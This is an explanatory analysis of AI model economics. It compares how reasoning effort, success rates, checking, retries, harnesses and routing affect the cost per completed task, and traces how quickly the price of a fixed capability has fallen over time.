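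Dollar figures like these depend heavily on the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index on September 4 and replaced it with version 5 in October. Fable 5.1 at xhigh cost $2.72 per task before the revision, $5.98 after it and $10.85 on version 5, while its score fell from 65 to 53 to 50. The model's token prices did not change, but the tests became harder and used more tokens. So costs and scores are comparable only within one version of the index.

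### The curve and the cost of one more point

The next table comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, which uses the second version. Token counts are output tokens per task.

| Effort | Fable 5.1 score | Cost | Tokens | Opus 5 score | Cost | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | $2.37 | 22,000 | 39 | $1.10 | 15,000 |
| Medium | 49 | $2.98 | 28,000 | 45 | $2.19 | 29,000 |
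| High | 51 | $3.91 | 38,000 | 48 | $3.61 | 46,000 |
| Xhigh | 53 | $5.98 | 61,000 | 50 | $4.88 | 61,000 |
| Max | 53 | $7.63 | 78,000 | 51 | $5.86 | 73,000 |

Scores tend to rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds a similar number of points:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

For Opus 5, *b* averages about 5.3 points per doubling. It falls from 6.3 between low and medium effort to 3.9 between xhigh and max, so the curve is slightly flatter at the top than a true logarithm. Fable 5.1's curve flattens sooner, with *b* falling from 5.7 in the first step to zero in the last.

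A plausible reason for this shape is that problems differ widely in how much reasoning they need. If some take a few hundred tokens and others a hundred thousand, each doubling of the token budget lets the model solve a similar share of them. The curve flattens when the model can't solve most of the remaining problems with any number of tokens.

A logarithmic curve makes each point more expensive than the one before. The marginal cost of a point is the extra spending divided by the extra points:

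| Step | Fable 5.1, per extra point | Opus 5, per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | $0.31 | $0.18 |
| Medium to high | $0.47 | $0.47 |
| High to xhigh | $1.04 | $0.64 |
| Xhigh to max | No gain | $0.98 |

The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so a reported rise of two points could be anything from just over one to just under three. The overall pattern is clearer. Opus 5's cost rose 5.3-fold over 12 points, equivalent to a compound increase of about 15% per point. At that rate, the first point above the low-effort score adds 16 cents and the twelfth adds 76 cents.

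At max effort, Opus 5 costs $5.86 for 51 points, an average of 11 cents each, but the last point alone costs $0.98. Whether that point is worth the price depends on the job. The index combines several kinds of score, so one more point does not mean one more correct answer per hundred tasks. Customers therefore need to measure how cost and quality change with effort on their own work.

The figures for GPT-6 Astra also include the effect of reasoning effort on waiting time. They come from Artificial Analysis and use version 5 of the index, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

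| GPT-6 Astra | Score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium adds nine points, while raising it from medium to max adds only five and takes about three times as many tokens and minutes. According to Artificial Analysis, the cost per task was $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max.

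The cost estimate for the 100-turn job assumed that every model uses the same number of tokens, which made Astra twice as expensive as Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that both models scored 53 at max effort, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Astra was cheaper despite its more expensive cache reads because it wrote 27,000 tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Fable 5.1.

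### Where more thinking does not help

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* come in groups of four close variants. The main score is the chance that a model gets all four right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. Occasional slips therefore lower this score much more than they lower ordinary accuracy. Higher reasoning effort raised the score substantially on mathematical and rule-following questions, but usually had little effect on questions about pictures.

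| Model | Math and rules, low effort | Highest effort tested | Vision, low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57% | 98% | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57% | 96% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55% | 98% | 67% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44% | 85% | 36% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 75% | 52% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 86% | 93% | 62% | 48% |

Averaged over the 18 models, higher effort raised scores by 28.5 percentage points on questions with strict instructions, such as a ban on certain words, and by 1.9 points on counting objects in images. A likely reason is that thinking lets a model check its working but can't recover a detail the model failed to see. Sonnet 5.5 is an exception, gaining 20 points on vision, though its score at low effort was unusually poor.

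A small amount of thinking often produces most of the improvement in score. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% overall with no thinking, 37% with an average of 1,000 thinking tokens and 45% with about 3,500, so the first 1,000 tokens brought 78% of the total gain.

Kelly and colleagues also report ordinary accuracy, the share of single attempts that are correct. The following table shows the price of an additional correct answer, calculated by multiplying the extra thinking tokens by December's output prices and dividing by the gain in accuracy. The calculation assumes that companies bill the same number of thinking tokens as they report, and leaves out any change in the length of the visible answer.

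| Model | Thinking tokens, low to highest effort | Accuracy | Cost per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 307 to 1,545 | 63.0% to 74.8% | $0.005 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 15 to 274 | 93.1% to 97.3% | $0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 to 204 | 94.9% to 97.8% | $0.26 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 to 6,616 | 90.9% to 95.6% | $2.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 to 2,951 | 91.0% to 93.4% | $4.71 |
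| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 to 5,162 | 89.3% to 91.2% | $5.17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 to 9,852 | 96.9% to 96.8% | No gain |

Accuracy has a margin of error of about two points for most of these models, so the figures for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are very rough. The companies still differ widely. Neon's extra thinking costs about 14 cents per question and brings no measurable improvement, while Luna's costs less than a tenth of a cent and fixes about one answer in eight. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. Extra thinking would help even less on everyday questions, which nearly every model gets right at low effort.

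Extra thinking can also make results worse, which researchers call overthinking. A model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and an agent that takes more steps has more chances to break something that already worked. Hydrogen's 14-point drop on vision looks like an example. But the test has only 51 groups of vision questions, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

The evidence is weaker for agents. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a score of 50 at xhigh and 49 at max on version 5 of the index, which consists largely of agent tasks. The one-point difference could easily be noise, but the extra spending brought no improvement. Anthropic usually uses the highest setting for its results, but it used xhigh for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of real-world programming. The company may have found that max did no better there.

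Agents can also do too little. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra at max effort took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on this test, though it was the stronger model overall. Its shorter runs may be part of the reason.

### A large model at low effort or a small one at high effort

A customer can often get the same quality from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons for longer. The larger model is cheaper if it uses few enough tokens to outweigh its higher price per token.

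In September, Fable 5.1's input and output prices were twice those of Opus 5. At low effort, Fable scored 47 at $2.37 per task, while Opus 5 needed high effort to score 48, which cost $3.61. Fable used fewer than half as many tokens, and its cache reads cost half as much. At medium effort, it scored 49 at $2.98, a higher score for less money than Opus 5 at high effort. Opus 5 was cheaper only for customers who could accept a score of 45 or less.

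When Opus 5 came out in July, Artificial Analysis found that at high and xhigh effort it could also outperform the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 at max effort for less money per task, although Opus 5's input price was 2.5 times as high.

OpenAI's smaller model nearly matched its larger one at a much lower cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort one point below GPT-6 Astra at max effort, for $0.72 per task against $3.26. Even at low effort, Astra cost $0.82 per task. Sol, which was four weeks newer, evidently didn't need nearly enough extra tokens to cancel out its lower price per token, which was a fifth of Astra's for both input and output. By November 17, GPT-6.2 Sol had caught up with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

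A low-cost model that is good enough for a task is cheaper than a frontier model at any effort setting. The Decoder reported that, on a group of business strategy and operations tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro at max effort cost about $0.03 per task and Fable 5 cost $3.48. Fable 5 scored 12 points higher. It cost more than a hundred times as much, while the cost of the frontier models above varies only three- to fivefold between low and max effort. Whether the low-cost model saves money also depends on how often someone has to check or redo its work.

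### Advertised scores and typical bills

Sellers usually advertise the scores their models get at the highest reasoning effort. Anthropic states that the scores on its Fable 5.2 page use each model's highest available effort unless noted otherwise. Effort settings can therefore differ within a single row. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at xhigh effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. Readers can't tell from the scores how much either result cost.

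Most customers don't run every request at the highest reasoning effort, and many never change the default, which is medium on GPT-6 Astra. Using a lower setting can reverse a ranking. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, Astra scored 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, both at max effort. A customer who chose Astra for its higher score but kept the default would have used a model that scored 52, at five times Sol's price per token.

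## The cost of a completed task

The costs per task in the previous section average over every attempt, successful or not. A customer who needs finished work also pays for the failures, and for someone or something to tell them apart from the successes. The cost per completed task covers all of this:

cost per completed task = (tokens × prices + checking) ÷ chance of success

The part in brackets is the cost of one attempt. Dividing it by the chance of success gives the expected cost of one acceptable result. This is because a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt needs 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average. At *p* = 0.5, half the tasks take one attempt, a quarter take two, an eighth take three, and so on, for an average of two.

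### Cost-of-pass and the human alternative

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula without the checking term and calls the result the cost-of-pass. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite, however cheap its tokens are, so the paper adds a human expert as a fallback. It assumes that the expert charges by the hour and is nearly always right. On each problem, the customer uses the cheaper of the two.

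The table gives the average cost per problem for a customer who has one model and one expert. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the dollar figures are old.

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.19 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| GPT-4o | $0.17 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| OpenAI o1 | $0.22 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
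| OpenAI o3-mini | $0.11 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

The competition figures are consistent with an expert cost of $20 per problem, or 12 minutes at $100 an hour. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the expert would have to solve 23 of the 30 problems, at an average cost of $15.33 per problem across all 30. With o3-mini, the expert would have to solve only three, and the model would add about three cents per problem. On hard problems, the price of the model mattered far less than the number of problems it left for the expert. On school arithmetic, every model cost about the same.

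Erol and colleagues also tested whether extra attempts lower the cost. Asking a model three or four times and taking the most common answer didn't lower it on any of their six tests. Having a model revise its own answer cut the cost by 25% on the science questions and 7% on a test of social bias, but didn't lower it on the other four.

### What checking adds

These researchers could grade every answer against a key, but most customers have no key and need a person to read the result or a program to test it. Suppose a frontier model costs $3.00 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a low-cost model costs $0.15 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time.

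| | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per completed task, tokens only | With $5 of checking per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | $3.00 | 90% | $3.33 | $8.89 |
| Low-cost model | $0.15 | 50% | $0.30 | $10.30 |

On tokens alone, the low-cost model is 11 times cheaper. With $5 of checking it costs 16% more, because it needs two checks per finished task and the frontier model needs only 1.1. If the frontier model costs *C*₁ per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*₁, and the low-cost model has *C*₂ and *p*₂, the two are equal when checking costs

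*K* = (*p*₂ × *C*₁ − *p*₁ × *C*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

which here is (0.5 × $3.00 − 0.9 × $0.15) ÷ 0.4, or about $3.40.

In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst note from the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) values ten minutes of an employee's time at $17. At that rate, $3.40 buys two minutes. A test suite can check code for less than $3.40, but few people could check a contract review in two minutes.

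Rolfes applies the $17 to each failed attempt rather than to each check, which gives the same break-even point. On a task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 per attempt and Meta's low-cost Muse Spark 1.1 costs $0.13. If Opus succeeds on 90% of attempts and Muse Spark on 75%, a completed task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark, including the $17 for each failure. Rolfes assumed these success rates rather than measuring them, and the ranking depends on them. If Opus stayed at 90%, Muse Spark would match its cost per completed task at a success rate of 87.6%.

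Some wrong results also get past the check. The consultancy DoiT accounts for them by adding the chance that a wrong result escapes detection, multiplied by the cost of cleaning up afterwards. The added cost also favors the frontier model. If the checker in the example misses one wrong result in 20, about 4.8% of the low-cost model's accepted results are wrong (2.5 out of 52.5), compared with 0.6% of the frontier model's (0.5 out of 90.5). At $100 per mistake, that adds an average of $4.76 per completed task for the low-cost model and $0.55 for the frontier model. The frontier model would then be cheaper even if checking were free.

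### Failures that repeat

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Rolfes objects that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so the formula understates the cost of a completed task for cheap models, which fail more often.

The effect can be large. Suppose the low-cost model averages 50% because it succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The easy tasks take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones ten, so the overall average is 5.6 attempts, not two. With $5 of checking per attempt, a completed task would cost $28.61 instead of $10.30.

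Erol and colleagues avoid most of this error by calculating the cost-of-pass for each problem before averaging. The objection applies mainly to calculations that use a single average success rate, including the one in Rolfes' own table.

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) traced about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures on a set of professional tasks to a poor understanding of the task or a poor approach. Retrying is less likely to fix such mistakes than to fix a random slip. Opus 4.7 was an expensive model, so the problem isn't confined to cheap ones, but it matters more for models that fail more often.

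A customer who expects failures to repeat can stop after one attempt and give the task to a person. If the person charges *H*, the expected cost is

cost = attempt + checking + (1 − *p*) × *H*

Both models now need one check per task, so checking no longer affects the comparison. The frontier model costs $2.85 more per attempt but leaves 40 fewer tasks in a hundred for the person to do, so it is cheaper whenever the person would charge more than about $7 per task ($2.85 ÷ 0.4).

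### GPT-5.6 Luna against Claude Fable 5

Measured costs sometimes favor the low-cost model by a much wider margin. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (July 30, 2026) states that GPT-5.6 Luna, then the company's cheapest current model, outperformed Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower.

Sun and colleagues, led from the University of California, Berkeley, built the test with more than 250 industry experts. Each task is a project that an expert has already completed, such as extracting the accounts from a company's annual report or simulating how plastic flows into a mold. The agent has up to five hours on a virtual machine with the relevant software. Programs compare its output with a hidden reference, and a language model does the grading in only about 7% of the published workflows. The agent passes a task only if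 it gets full credit, but its score also includes partial credit.

The comparison with Fable 5 rests on OpenAI's own figures. On July 9, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported scores of 50.3 for Luna and 40.5 for Fable 5, with Luna costing about one sixteenth as much. Three weeks later OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, which lowers its cost to about one eightieth of Fable 5's. OpenAI estimated the costs by simulation, based on how its models behave in normal use. It counted input tokens, generated tokens and tool calls at list prices, and warned that real results may vary substantially. The estimate leaves out the cost of checking work and redoing failed work. It is also a cost per attempt, and Luna passes fewer than a third of the tasks.

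Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists results and total costs for 152 public tasks. Snorkel, a data company that helps fund the test, doesn't sell any of the models below. The last column shows each model's total cost divided by the number of tasks it passed.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score | Total cost | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 63.2% | $1,340 | $23.10 |
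| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | 59.3% | $1,100 | $21.15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 49 | 56.5% | $318 | $6.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 49.4% | $235 | $5.11 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 45 | 55.0% | $91 | $2.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 45.1% | $3,985 | $97.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39 | 48.7% | $4,340 | $111.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38 | 50.9% | $21 | $0.55 |

Luna cost 95% less than Fable 5 in these runs, which supports OpenAI's claim about cost. Based on Luna's token counts, Snorkel appears to have used the price before the cut. At the later price, Luna's total would be about $47, or 99% less than Fable 5's.

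The claim that Luna performed better is weaker. Luna scored less than one point higher here, not ten, and the seven-task difference could be due to chance. Snorkel also warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of Fable 5 during the test. On the 38 hardest tasks, Fable passed three and Luna passed one. The safest conclusion seems to be that the two models performed about equally well and Luna was far cheaper.

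Rolfes wrote that the case for premium models would change if independent tests showed that cheap models had success rates within two points of theirs. These results meet that condition. Luna passed five more tasks than Opus 4.8, which Rolfes had called the best model for the money, at about a twentieth of the cost per passed task.

Newer frontier models are easier to justify. Opus 5.5 passed 20 more tasks than GPT-6 Luna, at $8.82 per attempt against $0.14. If attempts were independent, Opus would be cheaper once checking each attempt cost more than about $16, or roughly ten minutes at Rolfes' rate. If a person does whatever the model fails, Opus is cheaper when that person charges more than $66 per task. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the test's organizers, these tasks take people from hours to weeks. A company that would otherwise pay someone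 to do them should therefore prefer Opus 5.5, even though it costs 42 times as much per passed task.

A low-cost model's success rate also depends on its settings. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a November version of the test with 122 tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna passed seven tasks (6%) with reasoning turned off, down from 30% on the earlier version. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 30% on both versions, so the tasks don't seem to have become much harder, and most of Luna's drop is probably due to turning reasoning off.

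The ranking of models also changes with the kind of work. Fable 5 had a much clearer advantage on AA-Briefcase, the set of office projects from the previous section. The software company Arize reports that Fable 5 cost about $31 per task and Opus 4.8 cost $10.40, but Fable's rating was 231 Elo points higher, enough to win about 79% of comparisons. An Elo rating doesn't measure how often a customer would accept the work, so these figures can't be converted into a cost per completed task.

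### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and selects the input it receives at each step. The harness affects both parts of the formula, the tokens per attempt and the chance of success.

In Snorkel's results, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort passed 21.7% of tasks for a total of $447 with OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, as its harness. It passed 23.0% for $310 with ALE-Claw, which Sun and colleagues made by removing the parts of OpenClaw that a single task doesn't need. The simplification shortened the standing instructions by about 65%, and the cost per passed task fell from $13.55 to $8.87. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for about three times as much of the variation in pass rates and scores as the choice of harness.

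A larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compact long histories.

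| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The best result with the adapter was 99.9% for about $19,000, compared with 62.7% for about $26,000 in the standard harness. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the same rules again. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

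The adapter runs cost less and gave slightly better results at higher reasoning effort, although more effort usually raises the cost. A likely reason is that a model that reasons more before each move makes fewer useless moves, and each move requires another request.

People were still cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, which comes to about $17.78 per completed game. Astra's best run cost $18,800, enough at that rate to pay people for more than a thousand completed games, many times the number in the test.

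### Dividing work between models

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. The cost-tracking company CloudZero advises sending the routine 90% of requests to a mid-tier model and the rest to a frontier model. If the mid-tier model costs a fifth as much per request, this lowers the bill by 72% (0.9 × 0.8) compared with using the frontier model for everything. The 90% is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, and a router that misclassifies a hard request as easy lowers the quality of the result.

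Another method is to try the low-cost model first, check the result, and pass only the failures to the frontier model. This is a cascade, and its expected cost is

cost = cheap attempt + checking + (1 − *p*₂) × frontier model's cost per completed task

In the earlier example, with free automatic checking, the cascade costs $0.15 + 0.5 × $3.33 = $1.82 per completed task, 45% less than using the frontier model alone. If checking costs $5 per attempt, the cascade costs $9.59, 8% more than the frontier model alone with the same checking. The first attempt is worth making only if its cost, including checking, is less than *p*₂ times the frontier model's cost per completed task. If attempts were independent and the low-cost model met this condition, retrying it until it succeeded would cost even less than the cascade. A cascade makes sense because a model that fails a task tends to fail it again,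 and a different model may succeed.

The results from Agents' Last Exam allow a rough estimate for real tasks. GPT-6 Luna attempted all 152 for $21 and failed 114. If Opus 5.5 then attempted only the failed tasks, at its average cost, the total would be about $1,026, which is 23% less than using Opus for everything. With perfect checking, the pair would pass at least as many tasks as Opus alone. If the checker missed one in 20 of Luna's failures, the customer would receive about six wrong results as finished work, and Opus might have got some of those tasks right. The saving is modest because Luna fails three quarters of the tasks, and it would be much larger on easier work.

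Routing helps less when a cheaper model performs about as well. In the November version of the test, GPT-6.1 Terra passed 51 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 52. They produced similar numbers of output tokens, and Terra's input and output prices were a tenth of Astra's.

A strong model can also plan the work and a cheaper one can carry it out. OpenAI suggests using GPT-5.6 Sol to resolve the uncertain parts of a programming job and write a plan, then using Luna to make the changes and run the tests. OpenAI gave no cost or quality figures for this arrangement, but the 100-turn job from the section on caching, which cost $8.85 on GPT-6.2 Astra, gives an idea of the possible saving. If Astra works for ten turns and writes a 5,000-token plan, and GPT-6.2 Sol does the other 90 turns at a quarter of the price, the total falls by 68%, to about $2.85.

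Most of that saving comes from moving the rereading to the cheaper model. Sol starts with only the original material and the plan, so the customer doesn't pay for it to process Astra's whole history. The calculation assumes that Sol can follow the plan without extra turns. If Sol fails and Astra has to do the job, the customer pays for both, a total of $11.70. If checking is free, the arrangement breaks even when Sol succeeds about a third of the time ($2.85 ÷ $8.85).

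### Token prices and unpredictable bills

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense", according to CloudZero. Brockman argued that buyers should compare prices per completed task. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis also say that cost per task, not cost per token, determines what a developer can charge for a model.

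Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. But The Decoder reported that a full run of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult knowledge test, cost about $2,174 on Fable 5, only 10% more than the most expensive run on an earlier Opus model. Fable 5 also scored over seven points higher than Opus 4.8.

Brockman's argument also suited OpenAI, which was launching an expensive model. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did at its promotional price. OpenAI claimed that on DeepSWE, a programming test, Astra's best configuration beat Sol's at an estimated cost per task about 57% lower. Artificial Analysis, which Willison quotes, reported independent figures that are less favorable. On its own index of programming tests, it found that Astra scored two points higher than Sol and cost about the same, with both models at max effort.

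OpenAI still charges for Astra by the token, so the customer bears the risk that a task takes more tokens than expected. The French news site Next (2026) put the maximum price of a single Astra prompt at $33. That matches the combined price of the longest permitted input (922,000 tokens at the long-input cache-write price of $25 per million) and the longest permitted reply (128,000 tokens at $75 per million), which is $32.65. An agent can send many such requests in one job.

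The cost of past runs is only a rough guide for budgeting. Sun and colleagues' runs of Fable 5 in Claude Code on Agents' Last Exam cost about $2,400 in total. Snorkel's runs with the same model and harness cost $4,340, about 80% more. Differences in settings may explain part of the gap.

CloudZero notes that invoices list tokens rather than tasks, so a company that wants to know its cost per completed task has to record the spending and outcome of each job itself. The company also needs a fairly large sample. If the low-cost model in the example succeeded on 50 of 100 trial tasks, the margin of error on its success rate would be about ten percentage points. With $5 of checking per attempt, its cost per completed task could be from $8.58 to $12.88. The frontier model's $8.89 is within that range, so 100 trials might not be enough to show which model is cheaper.

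## How fast the price of a given capability falls

A trial like this also goes out of date, because within months a newer model can usually do the same work for less. The price of a fixed capability is the lowest cost of reaching a set level of performance at a given date. The newest estimate is that this price falls by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in December 2027. Other estimates of the yearly fall range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 900. Much of this variation comes from what each study counts as a price, which models it includes and how long a period it covers.

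### From a test score to a trend

To measure how fast the price falls, a researcher picks a test and a score, finds the cheapest model that had reached that score at each date, and fits a trend to those prices. Adamczewski (2025) did this for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. One of the scores used was 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% at its release in March 2023. The table shows the cheapest model scoring at least 33% over time, with input and output prices combined into one price per million tokens.

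| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 26, 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 10, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 13, 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months. Counting only the first and last prices, that is about 27 times a year. Adamczewski reported 40 times a year, from a line fitted through all six:

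ln(price) = *a* − *b* × years

Here *b* is about 3.7, so a price that follows the line falls by a factor of *e*^3.7 ≈ 40 each year. The formula uses logarithms because the price tends to fall by a similar proportion each year, not by a similar dollar amount.

The actual price fell in steps. It dropped twelvefold in one week of early 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, and hardly moved between May and December. The yearly rate of decline therefore depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

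### Thirteen times a year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) extends Epoch AI's earlier work to the summer of 2026, using five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, it uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning effort setting and token limit that reaches that score, so the result is a cost per question, not a price per token. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, it falls to about one thirteenth of its starting level in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079).

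In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the rates of price decline separately for different tests and for scores of different ages.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 47% | 13 times |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 times |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 times |
| A score that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75 times |
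| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 times |

If the slowdown in the last two rows is steady, a newly reached score becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and about 9 times cheaper in its second, which matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for lower prices. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, used Artificial Analysis's costs per task and found a similar fall of about thirtyfold over the previous year.

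Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, before competition and better technology bring the price down. Another likely reason the price falls is that the first model to reach a score often needs very long reasoning to do so, and later models match it with much less.

In the summary's main example, the cost fell faster than average. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released a model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question. Roodman and Bye call it o3, but that is the release date of the smaller o3-mini. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same at $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall in just under 18 months. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

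OpenAI's pricing decisions probably explain part of the difference. The company cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, 2026, one day short of 18 months after the older model's release. The timing suggests that the example uses the reduced price. If so, using Luna's launch price instead gives a fall of about 145-fold.

Roodman and Bye describe their numbers as reasonably representative but not exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. They have rougher evidence that prices have fallen at the same rate since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss, which would mean that some of the fall in price reflects investors' money rather than better technology.

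Another reader expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries and human checks. In the previous section's example, the frontier model cost $8.89 per completed task, including $5 of checking per attempt. If its tokens cost a thirteenth as much and nothing else changed, a completed task would cost $5.81, or 35% less.

### One trend for all scores

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from MIT, estimated one trend per test from models at every score. The researchers took the number of tokens each model used on a test from Epoch AI's records. They multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged, which they recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. If a model's price changed, they counted the new price as another data point. They then fitted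 this equation to each test:

ln(cost of the test) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × years

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain, so going from 75% to 90% counts as much as going from 50% to 75%. The coefficient *β*₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at a given time. *β*₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes over time, with the cost falling by a factor of *e*^(−*β*₂) each year.

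The main results cover only best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The three tests are a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. Brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | Data points | Yearly fall, all models | Data points |
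|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 53 | 3.8 times (2.1 to 6.8) | 135 |
| AIME | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 42 | 7.0 times (3.7 to 13.2) | 109 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32) | 13 | 1.6 times (0.4 to 6.9) | 21 |

A factor of 1 would mean the price didn't change, and a factor below 1 would mean it rose. Both intervals for SWE-bench Verified include 1, so these data can't show whether the price of a given level of coding ability fell. The coding costs are also less reliable, because cached text makes up much of the bill and Gundlach and colleagues had no historical cache prices, so they applied later ones to earlier dates.

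Some of the researchers' choices probably make the fall look faster. Keeping only best-value models removes later models that cost more without scoring higher, which biases the trend downward. This suits a buyer who always picks the cheapest adequate model, but it doesn't describe the whole market. The researchers also left out price increases. These usually happened when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model, and customers who still relied on that model had to pay more.

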